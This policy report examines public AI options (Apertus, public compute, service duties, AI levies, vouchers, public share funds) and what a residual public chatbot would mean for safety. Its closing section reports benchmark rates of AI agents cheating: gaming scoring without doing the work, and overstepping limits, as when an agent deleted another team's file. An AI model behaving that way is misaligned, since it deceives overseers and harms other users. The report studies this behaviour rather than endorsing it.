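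Better evidence comes from a 2024 randomised trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils from poorer communities in the United States. It tested Tutor CoPilot, a tool built by Stanford researchers that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to suggest what a human tutor might say next. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year. Current models are much better than GPT-4, so a similar tool might now do more.

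A school district would struggle to get that improvement as cheaply by hiring or retraining tutors. The tutors in the trial worked for a private company, FEV Tutor, which shut down abruptly in January 2025. The districts that had hired it had to find other tutors mid-year.

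## Public AI: systems built and proposals for a public option

Public AI means models, computing or services that are publicly funded, open to the public and answerable to public bodies. Governments have paid for a good deal of it in the past few years, but nearly all of it serves researchers and software developers, and very little could take on the users AI companies leave behind.

### Four things called public AI

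People use the phrase for four different things, and a country can have any one of them without the others.

| | What it is | Example | Who can use it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Chips and data centres | Empire AI in New York | Researchers |
| Public data | Text or records for training models | European weather records | Developers |
| Public models | Models that a public institution trains and releases | Apertus in Switzerland | Organisations with their own servers or a hosting firm |
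| Public services | A chatbot or similar tool, ready to use | The Public AI website | Anyone who is online |

A public option is a publicly provided service that people may choose alongside private ones. It needs the service itself as well as the computing power, models and data behind it, because someone appealing a benefits decision can do nothing with a supercomputer or a file of model weights. Public computing power, models and data can even help companies more than the public, as Europe's weather records helped Google DeepMind.

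Providing a service also costs money for as long as it runs. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* that AI differs from older free software in this respect, because running another copy of a free program costs almost nothing, while a large model needs expensive chips every time it answers a request (inference). Open weights (model files that anyone can download) are therefore of little use to people without chips or engineers.

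### Apertus

The best-known public model is probably Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released in September 2025. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 per cent of it not in English. They left out websites whose owners had refused AI crawlers, even when an older collection already contained the pages. Unlike most companies that release open weights, they also published the code and the steps for preparing the data.

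The main training run for Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 chips at once. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, put the computing cost at between $36 million (6 million hours at $6 each) and $100 million (10 million hours, including experiments, at $10 each). Those hourly prices look high, since some cloud firms rented comparable chips for $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, which would put the total at $12 million to $30 million. The team paid neither price, because it had a grant of time on a national supercomputer. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and some 80 others contributed.

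The current version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026 and also accepts images and audio (CSCS 2026). To make it, the team trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

Apertus was well behind the commercial models when it appeared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 69.6 per cent and GPT-5 more than 92 per cent. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus, estimates in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the model was then about two years behind the best American models.

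A more relevant test for public services comes from the Swiss web agency Liip, which runs a chatbot that answers questions about the city of Zurich. In August 2026 Liip put the same 20 questions to a version using Apertus 1.5 and a version using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports that Apertus averaged 4.70 and Luna 5.15 on a scale from 1 to 6. Luna did better on six questions, Apertus on two, and they tied on twelve. The gap was wider in ordinary use, where Liip's scoring software rated 59 per cent of Apertus's answers and 87 per cent of Luna's as good, though visitors did not ask the two versions the same questions.

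The comparison is a little unfair to Apertus, since its version had a weaker search tool and was given only half as much source text. But Liip set the lower limit on text because Apertus tokens cost about four times as much as Luna's, so a city on a fixed budget would face the same limit. OpenAI has also moved its free users to a newer version of Luna since the test.

Apertus mainly serves organisations. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a news site in Basel uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. The project's community lead told Swissinfo that Apertus had at least 70 such deployments and four million downloads in the first year. By comparison, Tan and colleagues count about 6 million downloads a month for one small model from Meta. Liip has not yet used Apertus for a client. Companies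 would have been willing to serve Ticino, but not on the terms it wanted for confidential files, so the canton gained independence from commercial providers. Apertus doesn't help an individual whom a chatbot company has turned away unless somebody builds a service on it.

### The service that hosts Apertus

The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit project, lets anyone chat free of charge with Apertus or with SEA-LION, a family of models from Singapore. It runs the models on chips donated by governments and companies around the world (Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025)). For the first month it had 115,000 chip-hours, equivalent to about 160 chips running around the clock, from donors that included Amazon and public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia (Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025)). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described the nonprofit's engineering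 resources as lean and said the launch was expected to draw thousands of simultaneous users.

This is the only system here that an ordinary person can open and use. It could take on some people whom companies refuse, but it has no duty to do so, and its small team is badly placed to supervise users in crisis. It is only partly public, because no public body has to answer for it. The project would like stable government funding, but it also mentions advertising and paid "Plus" and "Pro" plans, which OpenAI also uses to pay for free users. Until a government commits money, the service depends on donors who can withdraw their chips.

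Current AI, a newer and more ambitious partnership founded at a 2025 summit in Paris, aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes the partnership's first product, Alpha Chat, which volunteers and staff built in seven weeks. The chatbot, still an experiment, avoids presenting itself as a person and shows users how much time and energy they have used.

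### Empire AI and CalCompute

New York's Empire AI is a shared supercomputer for universities and research institutes. It has more than $500 million in public and private money and ten member institutions, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). Its second machine, which cost $40 million, began operating in August 2026 with more than 300 research projects waiting. The full facility should open by the end of 2027. The state has also begun to give smaller colleges and community colleges access through partnerships with the large campuses (*New York expands AI access across SUNY* (2026)).

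A New Yorker with no connection to a college gets nothing directly from Empire AI. The machine could run a public chatbot, but the chips used for it would be unavailable to researchers. Public AI also notes that national supercomputing centres are not set up to serve the public around the clock. To serve the public, Empire AI would need separate chips, a help desk and people to supervise risky conversations, which would more or less make it a different institution.

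California's CalCompute is still a plan. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI safety calls for a publicly owned cloud platform, inside the University of California if possible, with staff to run it and help people use it (the text is on Counsel Stack). The law provides for a 14-member consortium to design the platform, but the state cannot appoint the members until legislators provide the money, as the UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does* explains. The 2026 budget included no money for CalCompute. An outside group then formed its own consortium with the approval of the responsible state agency, and it plans to report by January 1 on who has computing capacity and who needs it (StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026)). The group's intended users are universities, nonprofits and community organisations. A legal aid office might one day use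 CalCompute to build a tool for clients whom a chatbot company refuses, but those clients would still depend on the office.

Meanwhile, California is buying commercial AI. In June the state agreed to a half-price deal with Anthropic for its agencies. Its largest university system, Cal State, had already paid OpenAI $17 million for ChatGPT on 23 campuses, and more than 3,000 people backed a campaign against renewing the contract (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight Over AI*).

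Some colleges are building their own tools instead. The San Diego Supercomputer Center helps run a network that linked 1,044 AI chips on more than 20 campuses by March (SDSC, 2026). *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) reports that some colleges are designing products to rival ChatGPT while still working with commercial providers. For students, these modest campus services are closer to a public option than CalCompute is.

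### What the proposals are for

Proposals for public AI have three main aims: access for everyone, independence from a few companies, and a yardstick for judging private firms. Most proposals combine these aims, but a project can achieve one and fail completely at another.

Sanders and Schneier want public institutions to offer AI at cost, like a utility, chiefly to counterbalance corporate power. The service would also be a yardstick, since people could see what AI costs and how it behaves when nobody is trying to profit from it.

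Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024) that the American government should have its own computing, models and experts so that defence and intelligence work does not depend on a handful of suppliers. They would also regulate the private industry somewhat like a utility. The health department's claim this October that only Claude could meet its needs lends some support to their argument. But a government laboratory could achieve everything they want without serving the public.

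The Public AI Network, which promotes the idea internationally, prioritized access, public accountability and lasting public goods in its 2024 white paper. A 2025 white paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, puts more emphasis on independence. Its goal is that there should always be at least one fully open model that comes close to the best commercial ones.

Tan and colleagues want both access and independence. They think governments should pay for inference and for adapting models as well as for initial training, and that institutions answerable to the public should host the results. They argue that companies can withdraw what they now give away, as Alibaba did in April 2026 when it ended free access to its coding tool. Joshua Tan helps lead the Public AI service, which would be an obvious candidate for the money. This is a reason to read the paper as advocacy, though its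 point about withdrawal is sound.

In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) go furthest on access by proposing to make it a legal right. They expect growing demand to force companies to ration free use. Their thought experiment assumes that 1.47 billion phone users each make 60 requests a second at peak times, for a total of 88 billion requests a second. That is nearly five times what ChatGPT received in a week in mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to demand. Free text chat has also become more generous since they wrote. But their fairness argument doesn't depend on a shortage, and it is stronger for agents, which companies do ration.

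### A yardstick or a residual service

A public option can serve as a yardstick, competing for every kind of user so that private firms have to match it or explain why they can't. It can instead be a residual service that gets only the people private firms don't want.

In 1932, Franklin Roosevelt called public power plants a "yardstick" that would show whether private electricity companies were overcharging. The companies later complained that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, looked cheap because it paid less tax and borrowed on better terms. To be a fair yardstick, a public provider therefore has to publish its full costs. In AI, price would probably matter less, because basic commercial chatbots are already free. A public chatbot could set a standard in other areas, such as privacy, freedom from advertising, or how well it answers in Amharic.

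The American debate over health insurance shows how a public option meant to compete with private companies could easily become a fallback for the people they avoid. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a public insurance plan to compete with private ones. Supporters hoped it would hold down prices. The Congressional Budget Office expected its premiums to be somewhat higher than the private average, partly because it would attract sicker people. The Senate dropped the plan, so neither expectation was tested. A public chatbot could become a similar fallback if it had to accept everyone while companies kept refusing teenagers or restricting medical questions.

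Residual services also tend to have less political support. In 1998 the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme found that countries which aimed benefits narrowly at the poor redistributed less, because middle-class voters had little reason to defend the budget. Later studies with more countries found a weaker link. In the United States, a 2025 law cut federal spending on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, by about $900 billion over ten years, but mostly spared Medicare, which covers nearly everyone over 65. Still, Medicaid has grown enormously since 1965, so a residual service won't necessarily decline.

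### What a basic service would cost

Suppose a public body offers free text chat to 10 million people. The University of Tartu in Estonia sells access to an open-weights model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for €0.30 per million tokens read and €1.20 per million written, or about $0.35 and $1.40 at $1.16 to the euro (University of Tartu's *OpenAI-compatible LLM API with access to chat, transcription, and embedding models*). If use matches the estimate for ChatGPT, at 1,340 messages per user per year with 2,000 tokens read and 400 written for each, the answers would cost $1.69 per user per year, with 94 cents for tokens read and 75 cents for tokens written.

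The table adds the other main costs. It also shows a residual service with 2 million users, more of whom need help from a person. The 0.15 per cent figure and the $2.50 cost of a review are the same as those for ChatGPT's users in crisis. The other assumptions about staff and users are guesses.

| Yearly cost | Assumption | Open to all, 10 million users ($ million) | Residual, 2 million users ($ million) |
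|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | $1.69 per user | 17 | 3 |
| Spare capacity for busy hours | As much again | 17 | 3 |
| Staff | 200 people at $200,000 each | 40 | 40 |
| Telephone help | $10 a call; one call a year from a tenth of users, or from half in the residual service | 10 | 10 |
| Human review of crisis conversations | $2.50 each; 0.15 per cent of users a week, or 1.5 per cent in the residual service | 2 | 4 |
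| Total (parts may not add exactly because of rounding) | | 86 | 61 |
| Cost per user | | $8.60 | $30 |

The open service costs about 1 per cent of the Universal Service Fund's annual spending. The residual service costs more than three times as much per user as the open service, mainly because its staff costs are spread over fewer users. As with the benefits phone line, a higher cost per user doesn't mean the service is badly run.

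These totals could easily be several times too low. If people sent 50 messages a week, and uploaded documents or asked for long reasoning so that the model read 8,000 tokens and wrote 1,500 per message, the open service would cost about $307 million, or $31 per user. Tartu's price may also leave out costs that the university pays in other ways. Using Apertus would also cost more. LLMBase's *Apertus 70B Instruct vs. GPT-5.5 (xhigh)* lists the first version of Apertus at 82 cents per million tokens read, more than twice Tartu's price for DeepSeek.

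Two rough checks suggest the range is reasonable. Public AI described its 115,000 chip-hours as what a city the size of Geneva uses in a month. At $2.50 an hour and about 200,000 residents, that comes to $17 per resident per year. Cal State's contract, which covered about 460,000 students for a year and a half, came to roughly $25 per student per year.

The estimate leaves out agents, the main thing free users of commercial chatbots lack. If one user in twenty ran agents that read 100 million tokens a month and wrote 10 million, those agents would add $294 million a year. A basic public service is affordable, but it would largely duplicate what companies already give away. The money would do more good if it paid for things they don't offer free, such as human help with an appeal or a closely supervised service for people in crisis.

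### Objections and replies

Running a model costs much less than building a good one. Tan and colleagues concede that European countries spread their public computing over so many national-language models that no project had enough to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. A consortium of 20 European institutions now has more than 10 million chip-hours, but Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" beside the leading open ones. Singapore at first trained its SEA-LION models from scratch, then mostly adapted models from Google and Alibaba.

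One reply is that countries should pool their money, as European governments did to build Airbus. Another, which costs less, is that a public service can use models companies have already released instead of a publicly trained one. Tartu runs models from DeepSeek and Alibaba on its own machines, and a company that stops releasing new models cannot delete the copies people already have. This answers the objection well if the aim is access, but it does much less for independence, because the public service would slowly fall behind once the companies stopped releasing models. Even Apertus depends on others to some extent, since it runs on Nvidia chips and its makers used an Alibaba model to grade its answers on controversial subjects.

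**A public model may be too weak to attract users.** This is a serious problem if the model is meant to be a yardstick, because it can't put pressure on private companies if users ignore it. The Apertus team replies that it never set out to compete with the frontier models. That is reasonable for a translation tool in Ticino, but not for a public option meant to discipline OpenAI. Tan and colleagues argue more convincingly that having a free chatbot today doesn't guarantee having one tomorrow. On this view, a public service is a kind of insurance and can be worth having even if few people use it in a normal year. It would need enough spare capacity to grow quickly, and legislators would have to keep paying for that capacity even when it looked idle.

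**Crowding out.** A free public chatbot would take some users from private firms, and taxpayers would pay for many people who already used a chatbot for free. The federal discount on internet bills seems to have had the same weakness. OpenAI would lose little if 10 million free users left. Small firms that host open models for a fee would be at much greater risk, because a subsidised service would sell nearly the same thing. Tan and colleagues reply that cheap public inference would help companies that build products on open models. That is true, but it wouldn't help the firms that host those models. A government could avoid most of the harm by paying these firms to run the service.

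**Political control.** People ask chatbots about elections, abortion and immigration, and a government that runs one will be tempted to influence the answers. Some users would also hesitate to tell a state chatbot about their immigration status or an undeclared job. To guard against government influence, the makers of Apertus kept politicians out and wrote the charter that guides its answers themselves. They checked the charter in a survey of about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with 97 per cent of its principles. Sanders and Schneier point out that keeping politicians out also gives citizens less control over Apertus than they would expect to have over a public water company.

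Tan and colleagues name CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the European Research Council as public bodies that have resisted capture. Neither has to answer voters' questions about a minister, as a public AI system might, so public broadcasters are a closer comparison. Their record is mixed. In 2025 the US Congress took back about $1.1 billion it had promised to public broadcasters after President Trump accused them of bias.

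An independent board, published instructions and a choice of several models would all help protect a public AI service from government slant, but the best protection is probably users' ability to leave. Users of a slanted yardstick service could switch to a commercial chatbot in seconds, while users of a residual service may have no alternative.

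## Alternatives to a public provider: service duties, levies and public shares

A government can try to secure access to AI without running its own chatbot. It can order companies to serve people, make companies pay into a fund, give users money or computing power, or take shares in the companies for the public.

| Method | Who pays | Who is served | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
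| Required free or cheap plan | The company and its paying customers | Anyone who signs up | Offer a weak model, or sell only to businesses |
| Equal-terms rule | Each customer, at the going price | Customers who can pay | Argue that the customers it refuses are different |
| Levy on AI companies | The companies and their customers | Whomever the fund supports | Book AI revenue as something else |
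| Vouchers or computing allowances | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | Whoever qualifies | Raise prices or shrink the free plan |
| Public shares | Existing shareholders | Everyone, in cash | Stay below the size threshold |

### A required free plan

A law could require large chatbot companies to keep a free plan, or to sell a basic one at a fixed low price. OpenAI called for something that sounds similar in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, an August 2025 opinion piece in Semafor. The piece argues for a "Right to AI" that starts with a strong baseline for everyone, and compares it to the right to a public education. Governments have the duty to provide that education, not textbook publishers, so it matters a great deal who would have the duty to provide AI.

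For now the duty would cost companies little, because they already offer text chat free. It would mainly make them ask permission before stopping, as AT&T had to in California. But companies are also wary of taking on a duty that is hard to give up. The duty would be hardest on small companies. If staffing a free plan costs $40 million a year, the guess used earlier for a public service, that is 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue but 80 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 million. The law would have to exempt companies below some size.

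Large companies could skimp on a service duty by offering a weaker model or longer waits. Anthropic could close the free version of Claude and rely on its business customers for revenue. Lawmakers could prevent this by letting companies choose between providing the service and paying for it, as California does with wheelchair-accessible rides.

### AI Neutrality

In *AI Neutrality*, a paper for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose a different duty for companies that let other businesses build products on their models. These companies would have to treat similar customers alike. The rule would ban "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. A company could not favour its own products or those of firms it has invested in, or charge customers for switching to a rival's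 model. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on Anthropic's Claude by default. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan think their rule would have prevented the cut-off. It probably would have, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its biggest rival was not in the same situation as other customers.

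The proposal would still let companies sell better service at a higher price. They could also turn away a category of customers, such as everyone under 18, if the distinction was reasonable. The rule is mostly about competition between businesses. A person using ChatGPT at home would benefit only indirectly, from having more products to choose from.

The draft bill's ban on discrimination would not make service affordable either. The ban is borrowed from section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which forbade telephone companies to discriminate. Section 201 also required those companies to provide service on reasonable request and at reasonable charges. The draft has no equivalent, so a company that charged every clinic $10,000 a month would comply. Even at the same price per token, a business serving Gujarati speakers would pay more than one serving English speakers, because the same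 conversation takes more tokens in Gujarati.

The bill's drafting needs work. It has no size threshold, and it defines a foundation model so broadly that a spam filter might count, which would burden small firms that pose no threat. The paper's security clause is clearly meant to let companies refuse customers for security reasons, but as written it only excuses them from having to protect against fraud and illegal activity. It does not plainly allow them to refuse service for that purpose.

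### A fund paid for by AI companies

A levy raises money but does not determine how the government spends it. The most detailed American plan for a levy began with *AI for America*, which Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, released in September 2025. It proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" paid for by the largest AI companies. The plan set no rate but suggested charging for heavy use of power, water and land; profits from AI-driven advertising tools; and windfalls from AI. Congress would not have to renew the fund's spending each year, so the fund would be less likely to lapse than the internet discount that ran out of money in 2024.

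Kelly turned the plan into a bill on September 24, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the bill would tax digital advertising, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms, and would start the fund with $30 billion, to be repaid later. The money would support job programmes, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits. Apart from training courses, hardly any of it would help people use AI. A House bill with similar aims, described in Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), would tax AI tokens and spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Either levy would have to pay for different things to work as a universal service fund.

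How much a levy raises depends heavily on what it covers. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The table shows what a 1 per cent levy would collect under six definitions of its base.

| What the levy covers | Amount covered | Levy at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| All revenue | $17 billion | $170 million |
| American sales, if they are 60 per cent of the total | $10.2 billion | $102 million |
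| Revenue minus computing costs, if those take half | $8.5 billion | $85 million |
| Sales to consumers, at about 20 per cent of the total | $3.4 billion | $34 million |
| Operating profit | None | $0 |
| Advertising | None | $0 |

The 60 per cent and the half are guesses, but the zeros are based on fact, since Claude carries no advertising and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. Two of Kelly's three taxes would therefore probably have collected nothing from one of the world's leading AI companies, leaving only the tax on usage. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make losses.

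A levy on all AI revenue is harder to escape, but large companies can still obscure how much of their revenue comes from AI by bundling it with other products. In January 2025 Google stopped charging $20 a month for its Gemini assistant on a standard business plan. It included Gemini in the plan and raised the plan's monthly price from $12 to $14. The AI revenue from that plan could be counted as anything from $2 to $14.

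A levy on gross revenue also favours companies that do everything themselves. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a coding tool, its maker passes $70 of that to Anthropic, and Anthropic pays a cloud company $40. Under a 1 per cent levy, the three companies would owe $2.10 in total. Google, which has its own tools, models and cloud, would owe $1 on the same sale. Noam's design for a telephone levy solved this by letting each carrier subtract what it paid to others.

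A tax on tokens has a worse side effect. Unless it exempted free use, it would push companies to cut the service that a universal service fund is supposed to protect. On the earlier estimate of ChatGPT use, a free user accounts for about 3.2 million tokens a year. A tax of 10 cents per million tokens would add 32 cents to the $1.70 annual cost of serving that user, an increase of almost a fifth, and that user pays no subscription to cover it. Companies also choose how to split text into tokens, so they could lower their tax by using longer ones.

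The telephone levy's base is shrinking, and the same could happen to a levy on AI companies if customers moved to running open models on their own computers, where nobody makes a taxable sale. AI companies' revenue is not shrinking yet. Anthropic's was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

### Vouchers and computing allowances

The full 1 per cent levy on Anthropic would raise $680 million over four quarters, enough to give 2.8 million people vouchers for a $20 monthly subscription for a year. Covering the 23 million households that used the federal internet discount would cost $5.5 billion a year.

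As with that discount, much of the money spent on vouchers could go to people who did not need it. Companies might also make their free plans worse once the government was paying for better ones. A voucher would do more good if people could spend it only on things that companies do not give away, such as agents. Even then, companies would not have to accept anyone, and one worried about lawsuits could still refuse a teenager who had a voucher. Larger vouchers for people who need close supervision would help, as the $20 credit did for costly users in the worked example at the start.

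In a podcast interview quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's computing capacity to use, resell or donate. He raised the idea again in a February 2025 essay, floating a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits that AI’s benefits may not be widely* (2025).

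Altman has not explained who would pay. An allowance worth $10 a month for each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $41 billion a year, about as much as OpenAI's annualised revenue.

An allowance has one advantage over a voucher. If chips became scarce and prices doubled, a $20 voucher would buy half as much computing, while a fixed allowance of computing would still do the same work. But people short of money would probably sell their allowances to businesses. The sellers might welcome the cash, but the scheme would then be a basic income whose value depended on the price of chips. An allowance for one company's model would also tie its holder to that company.

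### Public shares in AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, under which any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in newly issued stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, so existing owners would keep their shares but the public would own half the business. The bill covers data centres, AI chips, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI side. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors.

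Newsday reports that Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5 per cent of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 per person. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from dividends. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to provide that much. A dividend of 1 per cent, closer to what large American companies typically pay, would bring in about $200 per person.

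A payment of $1,000 would cover four years of ChatGPT Plus at the current price, so the money could make AI affordable, but it would not guarantee that anyone provided the service. The commission's goals include worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, but not universal access. Its directors might persuade a company to keep a free plan, though the bill does not require one. The public would also earn more when companies concentrated on profitable customers, so voters would have a financial reason to tolerate cream-skimming. The fund also could not rescue a failing supplier that schools or hospitals relied on, because the bill forbids bailouts.

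The tax could also discourage companies from growing. A firm with $190 million in AI receipts would give up half its stock if it won one more $15 million contract. After that, it would owe the fund another share for every new one it sold to investors or gave to staff. The bill has rules against splitting a business on paper or moving its headquarters abroad, but a firm could still avoid the tax by turning down work. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) casts doubt on whether a company such as Amazon could separate its AI business from the rest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government that owns AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally (reported by Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

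OpenAI has proposed a milder version. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), presented as "early and exploratory", suggests a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves open who would put in the money. Altman has elsewhere proposed that companies above a certain value pay an annual tax of 2.5 per cent of their value in shares, according to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own half of each company after about 27 years.

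Futurism objects that people need health care, food and housing that do not rise and fall with the stock market. They need the same stability in their access to AI. Payments from either fund would shrink in a crash, when companies would also be most likely to cut their free plans.

### What counts as a basic level

A free-plan duty or a voucher has to specify what people are entitled to. This was fairly easy for telephones, because a call in 1995 was much like a call in 1975. It was harder for broadband, where the Federal Communications Commission raised its standard for download speed from 25 to 100 megabits per second in March 2024, nine years after setting the old one. ChatGPT's free plan changed models between August and October 2026, so a law that named a model would be out of date before it took effect.

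Lawmakers could instead require the free model to be no more than a year behind the best one the company sells. That would keep the free model current, but it could waste money, because a new small model is often better and cheaper to run than last year's large one. Companies would also argue about which of their models was best.

A definition based on tasks would probably last longer. The regulator could require a free chatbot to explain a benefits letter in the user's own language, or to recognise symptoms that need an ambulance, without exceeding a set error rate. It would test each company's chatbot every year on new examples, so that companies could not train their models on the test questions. Each company could then use the cheapest model that passed.

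The list of tasks would still need revision. If the regulator applied the telephone law's test of whether most households already buy a service, agents would not qualify yet, because so few ChatGPT users pay. OpenAI's paper likewise says that people should need only useful, affordable AI to take part in the economy, not the most powerful models. That standard suits OpenAI, which already gives such a service away. It is reasonable for most everyday questions, but much less so in a dispute, where a tenant with only a free chatbot may face a landlord with a team of agents.

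## What a public option would do to AI safety

A public chatbot with a duty to accept everyone could end up with most of the users who are hard to keep safe. Suppose 1,000 people want a chatbot and 20 of them are high-risk, meaning they are unusually likely to be harmed by using it or to do harm with it. If companies keep 900 low-risk users, the public service gets the other 100, including all 20 high-risk users. High-risk people then make up 20 per cent of the public service's users, compared with 2 per cent of the whole group.

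Real companies don't sort people this thoroughly. OpenAI, for example, still serves people in crisis. But the extreme case makes the consequences easy to calculate. Suppose everyone uses the same chatbot, which seriously fails one in 20 high-risk users each year and one in 1,000 of the others. Suppose also that someone reviews each high-risk user's conversations once a week, at the $2.50 per review assumed earlier, or $130 per user a year.

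| | Users | High-risk users | Serious failures a year | Failures per 1,000 users | Review cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one service | 1,000 | 20 | 1.98 | 2 | $2.60 |
| Companies | 900 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | $0 |
| Public service | 100 | 20 | 1.08 | 11 | $26 |

The total number of failures and the total cost of reviews, $2,600, are the same either way. But the public service has to pay the whole cost with a tenth of the users, and its failure rate is about eleven times the companies' rate, although it runs identical software.

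Most people who saw those rates would conclude that the public chatbot was dangerous, and some would leave. If half of its 80 low-risk users left, a third of the remaining users would be high-risk and reviews would cost $43 per user.

Finding the people who need help does get easier. Suppose software detects 90 per cent of high-risk users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Among all 1,000 people, it would flag 67, only 18 of them high-risk. In the public service, it would flag 22, including the same 18, so reviewers would spend much less time on false alarms. It would miss two high-risk users in either case.

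### Staff, clinics and payments adjusted for risk

Specialist staff could turn this concentration into an advantage. If they halved the failure rate among high-risk users, total failures among the 1,000 people would fall by a quarter, but the public service's rate would still be nearly six times the companies' rate. Regulators would therefore need to publish rates adjusted for risk, as the American government does when it compares hospitals' death rates. Without that adjustment, the public service would still look worse than the companies despite being better. Some staff would also have to watch for people who want to do harm, as the Postal Inspection Service looks for criminals who use the mail.

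Reviewers who notice that someone is getting worse need somewhere to send that person. A public service may be able to arrange these referrals more easily than a company, because many clinics and crisis lines are also public. But people may tell a chatbot less if they know a clinic could hear about it.

A fund like Armstrong's could spread the cost among providers. Every provider would pay in $2.60 per user and receive $130 for each high-risk user it served. The companies would pay $2,340 for their 900 users, and the public service would receive that amount, net of its own contribution. A company that accepted a high-risk teenager would also receive the $130, so it would have less reason to refuse.

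Deciding who counts as high-risk would be difficult. Private insurers in Medicare receive more money for sicker patients, and they record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does for similar people. A chatbot provider could likewise flag healthy users as high-risk to collect $130 for each. It would also have to keep a list of users it considered suicidal, which would be dangerous. Paying by broad group, such as users under 18 or people referred by a clinic, would be less precise but harder to abuse.

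### Whether cheaper models are less safe

A public service with little money would probably choose cheap models, so it matters whether those are less safe. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

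Cheating here means satisfying the scoring system without doing the job properly, or crossing a boundary along the way. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The comparison between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Neon does not isolate the effect of price. Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, but Gemini 3.8 Flash also belongs to an older generation than Neon.

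Other pairs of models come closer to separating the effects of age and size. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, from the same month, in 1.1 per cent. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 per cent. The results are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), but they suggest that age matters more than size.

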